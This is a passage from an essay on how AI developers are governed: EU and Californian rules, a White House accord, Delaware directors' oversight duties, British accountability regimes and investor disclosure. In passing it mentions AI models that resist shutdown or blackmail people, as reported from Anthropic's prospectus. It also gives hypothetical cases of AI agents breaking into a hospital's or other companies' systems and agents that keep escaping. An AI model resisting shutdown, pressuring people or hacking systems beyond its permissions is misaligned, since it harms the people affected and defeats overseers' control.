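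Companies can combine much of the European and Californian paperwork. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) draws mainly on the EU code and partly on SB 53, and includes a section on who is responsible for risk. A developer that adopted such a framework worldwide would in effect apply the EU's division of roles in California. If it published the roles as part of its SB 53 framework, the attorney general could hold the developer to them.

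Illinois's SB 315 adds a requirement for annual independent audits from 2028. Models change more than once a year, so auditors will probably learn more about a company's procedures than about its latest model, and only if they can see internal records as well as published ones.

Required audits create demand for auditors, and some auditing firms may know little about AI or have other business with the companies they audit. California responded in autumn 2026 with laws that create a process for validating AI auditors, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026). Validation could exclude unqualified firms, but it would not by itself make an auditor independent of the client that pays it. Congress is considering the FRONTIER Act, which includes provisions on internal risk management and independent evaluation.

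### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Microsoft and Amazon did not sign. Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary* quotes the four "layers of controls and audits" to which the companies committed themselves:

1. Internal controls monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, especially in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. They should also keep models from hacking other systems.
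2. An internal team makes sure that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls are "operating as intended".
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of these people and makes sure that the company deals with what they find.

The internal team is hard to place in the three lines model. Checking controls resembles internal audit, but the team must also ensure that problems get fixed. If it designs the repairs, it will later check its own work. The accord also has no equivalent of a chief risk officer who questions whether a release is wise.

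Both the internal team and the outside auditor check whether controls work as intended, but not whether the company's targets are high enough. In the earlier release example, they could confirm that the filter meets its 95% target without assessing whether 95% is enough.

None of the four layers requires a company to publish anything or gives anyone the power to stop a release. Kumari's *US AI accord* points out that the accord also doesn't appoint a common auditor or specify a testing method. Mascellino reports that it creates no new legal duties, and that Trump called it morally binding and told reporters that AI companies should police themselves. The signatories agreed to meet regularly to set standards. Crowell & Moring notes that these meetings may raise antitrust concerns, since plaintiffs have already sued over alleged coordination to slow AI development.

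In *Schellman CEO*, Avani Desai (2026), the chief executive of Schellman, objects that the accord doesn't define who may carry out the assessments, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. She warns that two developers could therefore keep the same promise through assessments of very different quality. Schellman sells AI assurance and would probably gain from the accreditation and minimum qualifications she recommends, but her point is sound. A developer could hire the firm that designed its controls, limit the assessment to the controls that work best, and truthfully announce that an outsider had examined its controls.

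The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) reproduces a post in which Mark Zuckerberg called the accord "a significant positive step" that should give people more confidence in the technology. Zuckerberg signed it for Meta, so he has an obvious interest in that view. A better argument for the accord is that it names an internal checking team and an independent board committee, which SB 53 does not. Its vagueness on methods also helps while nobody knows which tests work best, because a detailed rule could force companies to keep using a poor test. According to the accord, it may make sense to turn the four layers into law over time. Until then, outsiders have little way to tell whether a company has kept its promise. So far, management has taken more visible steps than boards have.

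### Substance or paperwork?

| | EU AI Act and code | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | White House Accord |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who it covers | Providers of systemic-risk models on the EU market | Frontier developers, mainly those with revenue above $500m | Large frontier developers | Six signatories |
| Roles or processes inside the company | Oversight, ownership, monitoring and assurance, or another way to comply | Governance practices the company chooses; anonymous reporting channel | Safety protocols and incident reporting | Controls, checking team and board committee |
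| What the company publishes | Summaries, where necessary | Safety framework and model reports | Safety protocols | Nothing required |
| Who enforces it | AI Office | State attorney general | State attorney general and a new oversight office | Nobody |
| Highest penalty | 3% of turnover or €15m, whichever is higher | $1m per violation | $1m, then $3m | None |
| In force | August 2025; enforcement from August 2026 | January 2026 | January 2027 | September 2026 |

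All of these penalties fall on the company, and the next section discusses whether directors and managers can be personally answerable.

The size of a penalty affects whether a safeguard is worth buying. In the first section's example, the safeguard cost the company $40m a year more than it saved in expected losses, so it would break even only if it also avoided at least $40m a year in expected penalties. For a company with $50bn in turnover, a 3% yearly chance of the maximum EU fine has an expected cost of $45m a year, which is enough. A $1m penalty in California would not be enough even if it were certain, though lawsuits and bad publicity might add to the cost.

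Supporters of mandatory structures can point out that few developers appointed a chief risk officer or set up internal audit while both were optional. A risk officer who can cite a legal duty has a stronger argument than one relying on personal judgement, because a chief executive who overrules a warning may have to explain the decision to the AI Office. The duty also gives the regulator a specific person to question.

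Sceptics can answer that companies often create offices that change nothing. Words such as "appropriate" and "or equivalent" give companies wide discretion, and a monitoring executive can sign every release without scrutinising it. California's approach has a further weakness because SB 53 can penalise a company for breaking its own framework, which makes it legally safest to promise very little. Companies already had other reasons to be cautious about promises, as xAI's deleted thresholds showed. The EU is better protected against this because the code requires frameworks to be "state-of-the-art", and the AI Office can challenge one that is not.

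Some people who want the law to work share the sceptics' criticism. In an open letter to EU leaders, summarised in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), Pour Demain, two other groups and researchers including Stuart Russell argue that the most demanding duties depend on what companies declare about themselves. They want the EU to build the capacity to verify claims about computing power and test results, and to use its full powers, up to fines and removal from the market.

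The first months of enforcement give some support to both sides. Companies filed the required incident reports, but these did not give Virkkunen the full picture. However, the Act let her office demand answers about how the companies had changed their practices, which they could otherwise have refused to give.

The AI Office could test the structure itself by requesting records of past decisions, since signatories must keep track of their key decisions on systemic risk and provide them on request. The office could ask how often the monitoring executive's objections changed a release and compare the answer with test results from the same weeks. If a competent executive would find something worth changing in one release out of five, ten releases in a row would pass without a change only about 11% of the time. Such a record would be a good reason to interview the people who ran the tests, though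 it would not prove that the executive was a figurehead, since the models might have been unusually safe.

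## When are directors and managers personally answerable?

A fine takes money from a company, and so from its shareholders, even if a director or manager could have prevented the breach. In the US, shareholders can try to recover such losses from the people who ran the company. British and Australian financial regulators can act against individual executives. The American approach already applies to AI developers, although neither approach was designed for them.

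### Delaware's duty of oversight

OpenAI, Anthropic, Alphabet and Meta are all Delaware corporations, so Delaware law determines what their directors owe the company. Under a 1963 decision, directors didn't have to look for wrongdoing they had no reason to suspect. The Delaware Court of Chancery's *In re Caremark International Inc. Derivative Litigation* (1996) narrowed that rule. Shareholders said the directors of Caremark, a healthcare company, should have known that employees were illegally paying for patient referrals. The court held that directors must try to make sure that information about such problems can reach them. Lawyers call suits that accuse directors of failing in this duty Caremark claims.

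Ten years later, the Delaware Supreme Court adopted the test. As Holland (2006), in *Stone v. Ritter*, explains, shareholders must show one of two things:

- The directors "utterly failed" to set up any system of reporting or control.
- They set one up but consciously failed to monitor it, and so missed problems that needed their attention.

Either way, the directors must have known that they were not doing their duty. This makes bad faith hard to prove, since even gross negligence isn't enough. Many company charters also protect directors from paying damages for careless decisions, as Delaware law allows, but a charter can't excuse bad faith.

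In *Stone*, the bank AmSouth had paid $50m in fines and penalties after its staff failed to report suspicious transactions. A federal agency found that the bank's programme against money laundering "lacked adequate board and management oversight". But AmSouth had a compliance department of 19 people, and the board's audit committee reviewed the programme every quarter. The court dismissed the shareholders' suit because they had tried to "equate a bad outcome with bad faith".

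Shareholders also face a procedural obstacle. Because the loss belongs to the company, they must sue on its behalf, but the board normally decides whether a company sues. They must either ask the board to act or show that too many directors cannot judge the matter impartially, which requires detailed facts before the case has properly begun. K&L Gates' *Approval of US$237.5 Million Settlement in Boeing Derivative Action* (2022) describes how shareholders get such facts by demanding to inspect the company's records. Since Delaware amended its law in 2025, these demands mostly reach formal papers such as minutes and board presentations, and would probably miss an engineer's warning in a chat channel.

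### Blue Bell and Boeing

Directors are most exposed to personal liability when nobody tells them about an obvious danger. In *Marchand v. Barnhill*, Strine (2019) let a suit go ahead against the directors of Blue Bell, an ice cream maker whose contaminated products had killed three people. According to the complaint, the company had ten positive tests for listeria in 2014, but the minutes of that year's board meetings don't mention them. The directors did hear that an outside sanitation audit had gone well. The board had no food safety committee, no regular time to discuss the subject, and no rule requiring management to pass on bad results.

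Blue Bell's directors replied that the company had safety manuals, paid for audits and underwent government inspections. Strine said that none of this was a reporting system for the board. Because the company made almost nothing but ice cream, food safety was "mission critical", and directors who made no effort to stay informed about it could be acting in bad faith. At this stage judges take the facts in the complaint as true and decide only whether the case can continue, so the court didn't rule on whether the directors had acted in bad faith.

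Two years later, the Court of Chancery applied the same reasoning to Boeing, after two 737 MAX crashes killed 346 people. Potter Anderson's *In Re The Boeing Company Derivative Litigation* reports that the court considered airplane safety mission-critical and noted that outside authorities regulated it. According to A&O Shearman's *Delaware Court Of Chancery Upholds Alleged Safety-Related Caremark Claims* (2021), the shareholders had plausibly alleged that the board had no safety reporting system and did not respond adequately to warnings, including press reports about the crashes. The directors settled, and Boeing's reforms, described in a later section, included a board safety committee.

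In January 2024, a panel blew off a Boeing jet in flight. Workers had removed four bolts during a repair and never put them back. Shareholders sued again, but Zurn (2026) dismissed their claims in *In re The Boeing Co. Derivative Litigation*. The new safety committee had met at least 23 times in about two and a half years, and the shareholders had filled 95 pages with supposed warnings from reports to the board and its committees. Zurn, who had also decided the 2021 case, feared that accepting their theory would turn thorough reporting into evidence of disloyalty.

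Zurn used the term "red flag" only for an obvious warning that a company is breaking the law or heading for serious harm, and the warning has to resemble what later went wrong. She considered the problems in reports of inexperienced workers and defective parts to be ordinary risks of building aircraft. In 2023, management told the board that some staff were still wrongly certifying manufacturing steps and that efforts to stop this had not yet brought "meaningful improvement". Zurn did not count this as a red flag either, because management was working on the problem. This is generous to directors, who can apparently hear the same bad news for two years and stay protected as long as management keeps trying.

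*Delaware Court of Chancery Dismisses Caremark Board Oversight Claim Against Boeing* (Larkin, Bookout and Bannon, 2026) still advises directors to review their monitoring. This is sensible, since Boeing's directors won largely by showing that they had monitored extensively.

Delaware courts treat lawbreaking differently from business risk because directors have no discretion to break the law, whereas taking risks is part of their job. After a loss, a judge can't easily distinguish a foolish risk from a sensible one that went wrong. Zurn contrasts Boeing with Massey Energy, a coal company whose chief executive, according to its shareholders, knowingly violated mine safety laws to save money. She also cites a 2022 opinion in which the judge noted that no Delaware case had imposed oversight liability solely for failing to monitor business risk, but could imagine an extreme case that might.

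### Officers, settlements and insurers

Executives can face oversight claims too. In January 2023, the Court of Chancery held that officers of McDonald's owed the company a duty of oversight. Shareholders had accused the company's head of human resources of ignoring signs of sexual harassment and of committing it himself (Justia, *In re McDonald's Corporation Stockholder Derivative Litigation*). An officer's duty mainly covers their own area. At an AI developer, a head of research who hid a failed safety test from the board could face such a claim.

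The ruling had little practical effect on McDonald's. In March 2023 the court dismissed the entire suit, according to Simpson Thacher's *Delaware Chancery Court Dismisses McDonald's Derivative Lawsuit On Demand Futility Grounds* (2023). The claim against the officer failed because the shareholders had not first asked the board to sue him, which leaves some doubt about how much weight the January ruling carries as precedent.

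No Caremark claim reached trial for almost 30 years. Bloomberg Law's *Meta's $190 Million Settlement Gets Approval* (2026) reports that the first to do so was a suit against Mark Zuckerberg and other Meta directors, which went to trial in July 2025. Shareholders accused them of failing to stop repeated privacy violations at Facebook, including the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica's harvesting of users' data. The shareholders also claimed that the directors had overpaid in a $5bn settlement with the Federal Trade Commission to protect Zuckerberg from personal liability (Insurance Journal, 2025).

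The Meta shareholders sought at least $7bn but settled for $190m after one day of testimony, and the court approved the deal in April 2026. Zuckerberg never had to testify, and no judge ruled on whether the directors had acted in bad faith.

So far, the threat to directors' own money has been small. Insurers are paying under the Meta settlement, according to Bloomberg Law's *Meta Settles Cambridge Scandal for $190M* (2026). Insurers also covered the whole $237.5m settlement over the Boeing crashes, which The D&O Diary's *Boeing Air Crash Derivative Lawsuit Settles for $237.5 Million* (2021) calls one of the largest ever in a suit of this kind. The crashes had cost Boeing more than $20bn, according to Bloomberg Law's *Boeing Directors Agree to $237.5 Million 737 Max Settlement* (2021), so the company recovered about 1% of its loss. The directors still went through years of litigation and public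 criticism, which insurance could not spare them.

### The test applied to an AI developer

Suppose a Delaware company sells access to one general-purpose AI model. During an internal test, its AI agents break into a hospital's computers. The hospital sues, customers leave and the company loses $2bn. Its shareholders want the directors to repay that money.

A court would probably consider model safety mission-critical here, because the company, like Blue Bell, has only one product, and an unsafe model could ruin it. This would be more open to dispute at Alphabet or Meta, which earn most of their money from advertising. Their directors would still have a duty to oversee model safety, since Mayer Brown reads the McDonald's decision in the directors' favor as covering all risks, not just "central" or "critical" ones. But bad faith is easier to infer when directors neglect a risk that threatens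 the whole company.

Next, the shareholders could argue that the board had no reporting system. The directors would have a good answer if a committee had regularly discussed model safety and management had to report serious incidents to it. A safety framework that only executives used would not help them much, nor would an occasional remark about safety in a product update. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee would probably defeat this argument even if it had done its job poorly, because courts ask at this point only whether directors made a good-faith effort.

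The shareholders would then need a red flag. Here is how a court might treat four warnings to the board, judging by the Boeing decisions:

| What the directors heard | Would it count as a red flag? |
|---|---|
| The new model is much better at hacking than the last one | Probably not, because this describes a general risk |
| Testers skipped steps in some safety tests, and management is retraining them | Probably not, because management is dealing with it |
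| Agents broke into another company last month, and management plans to repeat the test unchanged | Probably, because the danger is specific and nobody is acting on it |
| The company's lawyers say the test would break the law | Yes, if the directors let it go ahead |

A warning about biological weapons would not help the shareholders, because it has little to do with the attack on the hospital.

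Finally, they would have to show that the directors knowingly ignored their duty. If the board discussed the earlier break-in and approved a repair that turned out to be too weak, the directors would probably not be liable. They might be liable if they read the report and moved on to the next item.

New AI laws make the shareholders' case easier by turning some business risks into legal ones. California's SB 53 requires a large developer to follow its own safety framework. Suppose the framework says that agents may run only on isolated computers, and the directors knowingly approve a test on computers with internet access. Delaware courts don't treat causing the company to break the law in this way as a business judgement. California can seek only $1m for the violation, but shareholders could claim the whole $2bn if they prove that the violation caused the loss. If the framework were vague,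 a violation would be much harder to prove.

No Delaware court appears to have ruled on an oversight claim about dangerous AI models. California's lawsuit over the Hugging Face attack is a state enforcement action against OpenAI, not a shareholder claim. Elon Musk's 2024 lawsuit named Sam Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, but accused them of abandoning the organisation's charitable purpose.

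### Public benefit corporations

The oversight duty protects the company, so, like the risk management that directors oversee, it covers only the company's own losses. If an accident costs society $100bn and the company $10bn, shareholders can claim at most $10bn from the directors, and any money they win goes to the company. The victims have to sue the company separately.

Directors of Anthropic and OpenAI Group have slightly different duties because both companies are public benefit corporations. Delaware law requires these directors to balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people the company's conduct materially affects, and the public benefit named in its charter. A board can therefore delay a profitable release to protect the public with less fear that shareholders will sue over the lost profit.

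Members of the public can't sue if the directors balance badly, because the law expressly says that these provisions don't give directors a duty to them. Only shareholders can enforce the balance, and together they must own at least 2% of the shares or, in a listed company, shares worth $2m if that is less. In a private company worth $1 trillion, the plaintiffs would need $20bn in shares, so a stock market listing would let far more investors sue. They would still be unlikely to win, because directors satisfy their duty with any informed and disinterested decision that a person of sound judgement could approve.

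OpenAI accepted a stricter rule in its 2025 agreement with Delaware. On safety and security, the directors of its business must consider only the company's mission, not shareholders' returns, so they could not defend a dangerous release by saying a delay would have cost too much. But shareholders have little reason to enforce a rule that excludes their returns, so enforcement depends mostly on the state's attorney general.

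### Senior managers in Britain and Australia

British regulators can punish a banker without proving bad faith. After the 2007–08 crisis, the Parliamentary Commission on Banking Standards concluded that senior bankers had avoided blame by pleading ignorance or hiding behind collective decisions. Parliament responded with the Senior Managers and Certification Regime, which has applied to banks since 2016 and to most other financial firms since 2019.

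Under the regime, people need regulators' approval to hold the most senior jobs. At a large bank these include the chief executive, the chief risk officer, the head of internal audit and the chairs of the board's risk and audit committees. Each has a statement of responsibilities, a short document setting out what they are answerable for. The bank also keeps a map of these responsibilities so a regulator can see who is in charge of what and whether anything is missing. The firm itself must certify every year that less senior staff who could still do serious harm are fit for their jobs.

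The "duty of responsibility" lets a regulator act against a senior manager if it can prove that the firm broke a rule, that the manager was responsible for that part of the business, and that the manager didn't take reasonable steps to prevent the breach. Parliament originally wanted managers to prove that they had taken such steps, but moved the burden of proof to the regulator before the regime began.

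In the earlier example, a developer's engineers loosened a filter just before release. A Delaware court would ask whether the directors had consciously ignored their duty. Under a British-style regime, a regulator could ask the head of product why nobody had retested the filter, and an honest but careless mistake might be enough for a penalty.

Separate rules make senior bankers wait for much of their bonuses and let banks cancel or reclaim the money if misconduct comes to light. The minimum wait for senior managers was seven years until regulators shortened it to four in 2025.

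Few of the published penalties concern poor management of a risk. In the clearest example, the Prudential Regulation Authority fined Carlos Abarca, the former chief information officer of the bank TSB, £81,620 in 2023. TSB had moved its customers to a new computer system in 2018, and many could not use their accounts. It had relied on a sister company to prepare the system, and Abarca had not made sure that TSB properly checked whether that company was ready. An AI executive could easily make the same mistake by accepting a team's word that a safeguard works. TSB itself paid £48.65m, almost 600 times as much as Abarca.

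In a better-known case, Jes Staley, then chief executive of Barclays, tried to find out who wrote an anonymous letter to the bank. Regulators fined him £642,430 in 2018 and Barclays cut his bonus by £500,000, but he kept his job. Parliament also made it a crime, punishable by up to seven years in prison, to make a reckless decision that causes a bank to fail, but prosecutors have apparently never used the offence.

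A small number of cases could mean that managers have become more careful, or that regulators find the duty hard to enforce. The Prudential Regulation Authority evaluated the regime in 2020 and reported that about 95% of the firms it surveyed saw a positive effect on behaviour. However, it was assessing its own regime, it supervises the firms it surveyed, and it had no comparable group of banks without the regime. In 2025 the British government proposed halving the regime's administrative burden. It evidently thought the paperwork had become excessive, though it wanted to keep individual accountability.

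Australia has a similar system, the Financial Accountability Regime, which has covered banks since March 2024 and insurers and pension funds since March 2025. Executives must take reasonable steps to prevent serious failures in their areas, and firms must hold back part of executives' bonuses for at least four years. Regulators can disqualify executives, but the law has no direct fine for executives who fail to take these steps.

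### Should AI developers have to name a responsible manager?

Campos and colleagues want every major risk to have a named owner, and Rosenbacke and colleagues want the public to know who is accountable for approving a release. Neither proposal by itself puts that person at legal risk. An early version of SB 1047, California's 2024 bill on frontier models, would have gone further by making developers certify their compliance under penalty of perjury, so anyone who signed a false certificate could have been prosecuted. Legislators removed that penalty before passing the bill, which the governor then vetoed.

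British financial regulators asked firms whether they needed a dedicated senior manager for AI, and reported in 2023 that most respondents thought existing roles were enough. That is reasonable for a bank, where the head of lending can answer for an AI system that approves loans. Frontier AI developers have no comparable regime that makes specific managers answerable for each part of the business.

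A named manager has a personal reason to ask awkward questions before a release, while changes are still possible. Like the monitoring role in the EU code, the position would also give the manager a stronger argument inside the company and give the regulator someone to question. Personal liability strengthens the manager's argument further, because an executive who says "I could be banned from this industry if I sign" is hard to overrule.

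The most serious objection is that companies would choose a scapegoat. A developer could give the title to a compliance officer with no power over releases, then dismiss that person after an accident. Lawmakers could prevent this by requiring the named manager to approve each release and by holding the chief executive responsible as well. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer can already withhold approval, so the company would have to change relatively little.

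Managers might also protect themselves with paperwork, collecting reports and reassuring emails to prove that they took reasonable steps. Boeing's directors benefited from their long record of reports even though the defects continued. Some of this paperwork is useful, because a manager has to ask for a test before there can be a record of one. A regulator could discourage useless paperwork by judging managers on what they did after a bad result, not on how many documents they kept.

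Good candidates are already scarce, and some would refuse a job that could end their careers. The Caremark court made a similar point about directors when it defended its demanding test for liability. A duty limited to reasonable steps should deter fewer people than liability for every accident, but developers would probably still have to pay more to fill the post.

Penalties would also have to be large enough to matter to people with valuable shares. In the earlier example, a risk officer with $100m in shares lost $2m by delaying a release but avoided only $1m in expected losses. A fine the size of Abarca's would hardly affect that calculation. Suppose instead that the officer had to keep half the shares for four years and would forfeit them for failing to take reasonable steps. After an accident that cut the share price by 20%, those shares would be worth $40m. If there is a 5% chance of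 an accident and a 50% chance that the regulator then proves its case, the expected loss from forfeiture is $1m. Delaying the release would avoid that loss too, so the officer would break even.

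## What do investors learn about AI risk, and what can they do?

Shareholders sue directors after damage has already happened. Before an accident, they can read the company's disclosures, vote at its meetings or sell their shares, and the largest investors can negotiate terms before they invest. Federal securities law sets the minimum that companies listed in the United States must disclose to investors.

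### What US rules ask for

Three disclosure rules matter most for AI, although the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) wrote none of them for that purpose.

| Subject | What the company must disclose | What it can leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Risk factors | The material factors that make its shares risky | How likely each danger is and what the company is doing about it |
| Board oversight | The board's role in overseeing risk | Whether any committee handles AI and what it has decided |
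| Cybersecurity | How the company manages the risk, which committee oversees it and what expertise the responsible managers have; material incidents within four business days of judging them material | Attacks by its own AI that endanger only other people's systems |

A fact is material if there is a substantial likelihood that a reasonable investor would consider it important. For an event that may never happen, courts consider both how likely it is and how large its effect on the company would be. In the first section's example, an accident that would cost society $100bn had an expected cost to the company of $10m a year. A company worth $1 trillion could argue that the accident isn't material, because $10m is 0.001% of its value.

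Most companies would mention such an accident anyway, because a warning helps them defend against a later lawsuit. Investors therefore get long lists of risks with little indication of which matter most.

The cybersecurity rule, adopted in 2023, defines an incident as an event that endangers the company's own systems or data. If a developer's agents broke into a hospital's computers, the four-day deadline might not apply. The company might still have to disclose the break-in elsewhere, but only if it mattered to investors.

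### How many companies disclose AI risk

The business research group The Conference Board and the data firm ESGAUGE found that 72% of S&P 500 companies disclosed at least one material AI risk in their annual reports in 2025, up from 12% in 2023. The accounting firm EY examined 80 of the Fortune 100 companies in 2025 and found that 40% had given a board committee responsibility for AI, up from 11% a year earlier.

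These counts measure what companies write. A retailer worried about its chatbot's mistakes counts the same as a company that trains frontier models. Some of the increase may come from lawyers copying each other's warnings.

Microsoft's annual report for the year to June 2025 is typical of those from large AI developers. Microsoft warned that flawed AI could damage its reputation, put it at a competitive disadvantage or make it liable. It acknowledged that poor practices by Microsoft or other companies could harm individuals, customers or society. But it did not estimate that harm, and mostly discussed it as a possible cause of lawsuits, regulation or bad publicity for Microsoft. This is what the rule requires, since the report is written for Microsoft's shareholders.

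### Anthropic's offering document

A company selling shares to the public for the first time must publish a prospectus, which is usually much more detailed than an annual report. Anthropic filed the first public version of its prospectus in October 2026. On 20 November, Anthropic (2026) announced that it had completed the sale of 1.127 billion shares at $83 each, about $94bn in total.

The risk factors fill 93 of the original filing's 335 pages, and some concern harm to the public. Anthropic warns of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", and according to CBS News it describes models that might resist shutdown, blackmail people or break into other organisations' systems. It also admits that new models could arrive too quickly for it to evaluate them. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* reports that the risks also include biological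 weapons and economic disruption greater than earlier technologies caused.

Other risk factors concern Anthropic's own losses from causes such as copyright disputes, special taxes on AI, lawsuits over what its models do and the theft of its technology. The same event can belong in both groups. If a spy posing as an employee stole a model, Anthropic would lose valuable property, and the thief could use the model to harm the public.

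Mowshowitz thinks the filing plays down both the danger and Anthropic's willingness to pay for safety. In his reading, it mentions existential risk only briefly, treats the problem of controlling AI as fairly ordinary, and presents automated AI research as necessary to keep up with rivals. Even 93 pages of warnings can give the worst danger very little space. The law may encourage such a long list. Investors can sue over a seriously misleading prospectus without proving that the company meant to deceive them, so mentioning every danger is safer than promising costly precautions.

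Ownership disclosures are the most useful for judging Anthropic's internal checks. Jared Kaplan, who became its Responsible Scaling Officer in 2024, held about 242 million shares on 30 September, including certain options, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. At the offer price they were worth about $20bn, 200 times the stake of the risk officer in the earlier example. If a safety delay cut the company's value by 2%, Kaplan would lose about $400m on paper. The co-founders have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth, which weakens his incentive to avoid such a delay but may not remove it.

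Lock-up rules limit how soon insiders can sell. Each co-founder planned to sell about $260m of stock in the offering, according to Business Today's *Anthropic IPO*. Apart from that sale, the co-founders and other large holders must wait up to 365 days, although The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026) reports that some shares can be sold earlier. Other employees could sell up to 10% of their holdings on the first day.

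The prospectus also describes a board committee on safety and risk. According to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, its two members at the time of filing were Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. Narasimhan works in an industry that must prove its products safe before selling them, but neither man is an AI safety researcher. Because the Long-Term Benefit Trust elects most of its directors, Anthropic counts as a "controlled company" under Nasdaq rules and is exempt from some requirements on independent directors. Anthropic has used the exemption to put its president, Daniela Amodei, on the committee that nominates directors.

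### SpaceX and OpenAI

xAI's parent, SpaceX, listed in June 2026. Swift (2026), in *SpaceX US securities filing reveals xAI details, insight into AI regulatory risks*, describes the filing's account of the legal risks around xAI's chatbot, Grok, as "unvarnished". SpaceX warned that Grok's "Spicy" and "Unhinged" modes, which have fewer safety filters, could attract regulators and damage its reputation. It had set aside $530m for possible litigation losses across the company, some of which could come from complaints about sexualised images, according to *SpaceX Listed Grok’s ‘Spicy’ Mode as a Risk in Its IPO Filing*.

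Satter, Wang and Dastin of Reuters report that the images included nearly naked women and children. In its filing, SpaceX treated the resulting inquiries as a risk of lawsuits and of losing access to markets. Investors can use the $530m figure to value the company, but it doesn't measure the harm to the people in the images.

A filing can leave gaps even on matters that plainly concern investors. Bloomberg Government's *SpaceX IPO Filing Draws Investor Scrutiny Over xAI Omissions* (2026) reports that SOC Investment Group, a shareholder group, complained to the SEC that SpaceX had not mentioned the departure of xAI co-founders after the merger. Investors may likewise have to learn from the press that safety staff have left a developer.

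OpenAI has not published an offering document. It filed one confidentially with the SEC in June 2026 (Eadicicco and Duffy, 2026, *OpenAI files for IPO*), so the SEC's staff can read its risk factors but investors generally can't. OpenAI isn't planning to list before 2027, according to Mascarenhas and Lipschultz in *Anthropic IPO raises $107.3 billion, surpassing SpaceX's record debut*. Altman has said that it delayed the listing to deal with safety concerns. If so, OpenAI put off raising money for safety reasons, but the delay also makes the public wait longer to read the company's list of risks.

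### Proposals, votes and proxy advisers

Shareholders of a listed company can put a proposal to a vote at its annual meeting. Most proposals are requests that the board can legally ignore, though directors dislike ignoring a large vote. Under thresholds that the SEC set in 2020, someone with $25,000 in shares must have held them for a year before making a proposal. A person who first bought Anthropic shares at its listing would have to wait until November 2027.

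Two of the best-supported shareholder proposals on AI came from the AFL-CIO, an American federation of trade unions. It asked Apple and Netflix to report on how they use AI and what ethical guidelines they follow. The proposals failed in 2024, with about 38% of the votes at Apple and 43% at Netflix. Neither company trains the kind of model that most worries safety researchers.

Where investors can vote on proposals, insiders at AI companies often have enough votes to defeat any of them. Elon Musk would hold about 82.4% of SpaceX's votes after its listing, according to the company's *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), so a proposal he opposed could win at most 17.6%. Anthropic's co-founders hold 50.1% of the votes on such proposals, so one they opposed could win at most 49.9%.

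Companies have also gained more freedom to keep shareholder proposals off the ballot. They used to ask the SEC's staff whether they could properly exclude one. In November 2025 the staff announced that it would stop answering most of these requests until the following autumn, so companies had to rely mainly on their own lawyers. A shareholder who disagrees with an exclusion can sue, but suing costs far more than writing a proposal.

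Large investors vote at thousands of meetings a year, and many buy voting recommendations from firms called proxy advisers. Glass Lewis, one of the two largest, announced that from 2025 it might recommend voting against directors whose poor oversight of AI had caused "material harm to shareholders". This wording leaves out harm to the public, and the policy applies only after harm has occurred. Glass Lewis also plans to stop issuing a single set of standard recommendations in 2027, so clients who want stricter votes on AI will have to choose them.

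### When a company misleads investors

Most of the SEC's cases over false claims about AI, often called AI washing, have involved companies that exaggerated what their technology could do. In 2024 two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, paid a combined $400,000 for overstating their use of AI. In 2025 the SEC and federal prosecutors accused Albert Saniger, founder of the shopping app Nate, of raising over $42m by falsely claiming that AI completed customers' purchases. They alleged that workers in the Philippines and elsewhere did much of the work by hand.

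An older case may be more relevant to safety. In 2019 Facebook paid $100m to settle SEC charges that it had misled investors about the misuse of users' data. For more than two years it had described misuse as something that might happen, although it already knew about the Cambridge Analytica affair. By the same reasoning, a developer whose agents have broken into other companies' systems shouldn't tell investors only that agents "could" do so. Anthropic's prospectus cites its recent cybersecurity incidents as an example of the risk, which gives the company some protection against such a charge.

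This reasoning helps investors who were deceived. If a developer truthfully disclosed that its agents kept escaping, securities law would not require it to stop them.

### What large private investors can demand

An investor offering billions can ask for terms that ordinary shareholders don't get. In 2025 the Japanese company SoftBank led a $40bn investment round in OpenAI, with the right to halve the round if OpenAI did not restructure by the end of that year. The condition did not concern the safety of OpenAI's models. OpenAI wanted to restructure anyway and met the deadline.

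Several of Anthropic's largest investors also sell to it. Its $26bn private share sale went to AMD, Broadcom, Alphabet, Microsoft, Nvidia and TSMC, all of which make chips or rent out computing power. Google and Amazon each hold a stake worth more than $100bn at the offer price, and Anthropic plans to spend $111bn on Google's cloud services and $110bn on Amazon's. Mowshowitz explains that Google and Amazon hold shares without votes, so they can't vote for directors or proposals. They could still offer Anthropic worse terms on the next contract or refuse to invest more.

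Anthropic must pay for much of this computing power even if it goes unused, so a short pause in training would cost these suppliers little at first. They would lose more if the pause led Anthropic to order less later. An investor that profits from both the shares and the contracts has an unusually strong reason to want Anthropic to grow.

The contracts also put pressure on Anthropic itself. According to The Tech Portal, the company's commitments total about $895bn, with $69.8bn due within a year. Third-quarter revenue was $17.0bn, or $67.8bn over a year at that rate, so without further growth it would not quite cover the coming year's commitments, even before salaries. Anthropic could still afford to delay a model, because its $131.8bn in cash and short-term investments is almost twice what is due within the year.

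### Do diversified investors want more caution?

Some investors own a small part of nearly every listed company, usually through an index fund. According to an argument often called universal ownership, they should care about harm that one company imposes on others, because they own part of those companies too.

For example, suppose the accident from the first section would cost the developer $10bn, other listed companies $60bn, and people and organisations without shares $30bn. Suppose also that a safeguard costing the developer $50m a year would prevent it.

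| | Investor with 5% of the developer only | Fund with 5% of every listed company |
|---|---|---|
| Loss if the accident happens | $500m | $3.5bn |
| Expected loss per year at 1 in 1,000 | $0.5m | $3.5m |
| Share of the safeguard's yearly cost | $2.5m | $2.5m |
| Net result of the safeguard per year | A loss of $2m | A gain of $1m |

The fund wants the safeguard, but the other investor doesn't. A fund that owned several competing developers would also gain less when one of them rushed to overtake another. But it would still ignore the $30bn that falls outside the stock market. If other listed companies lost less than $40bn, the fund would oppose the safeguard too.

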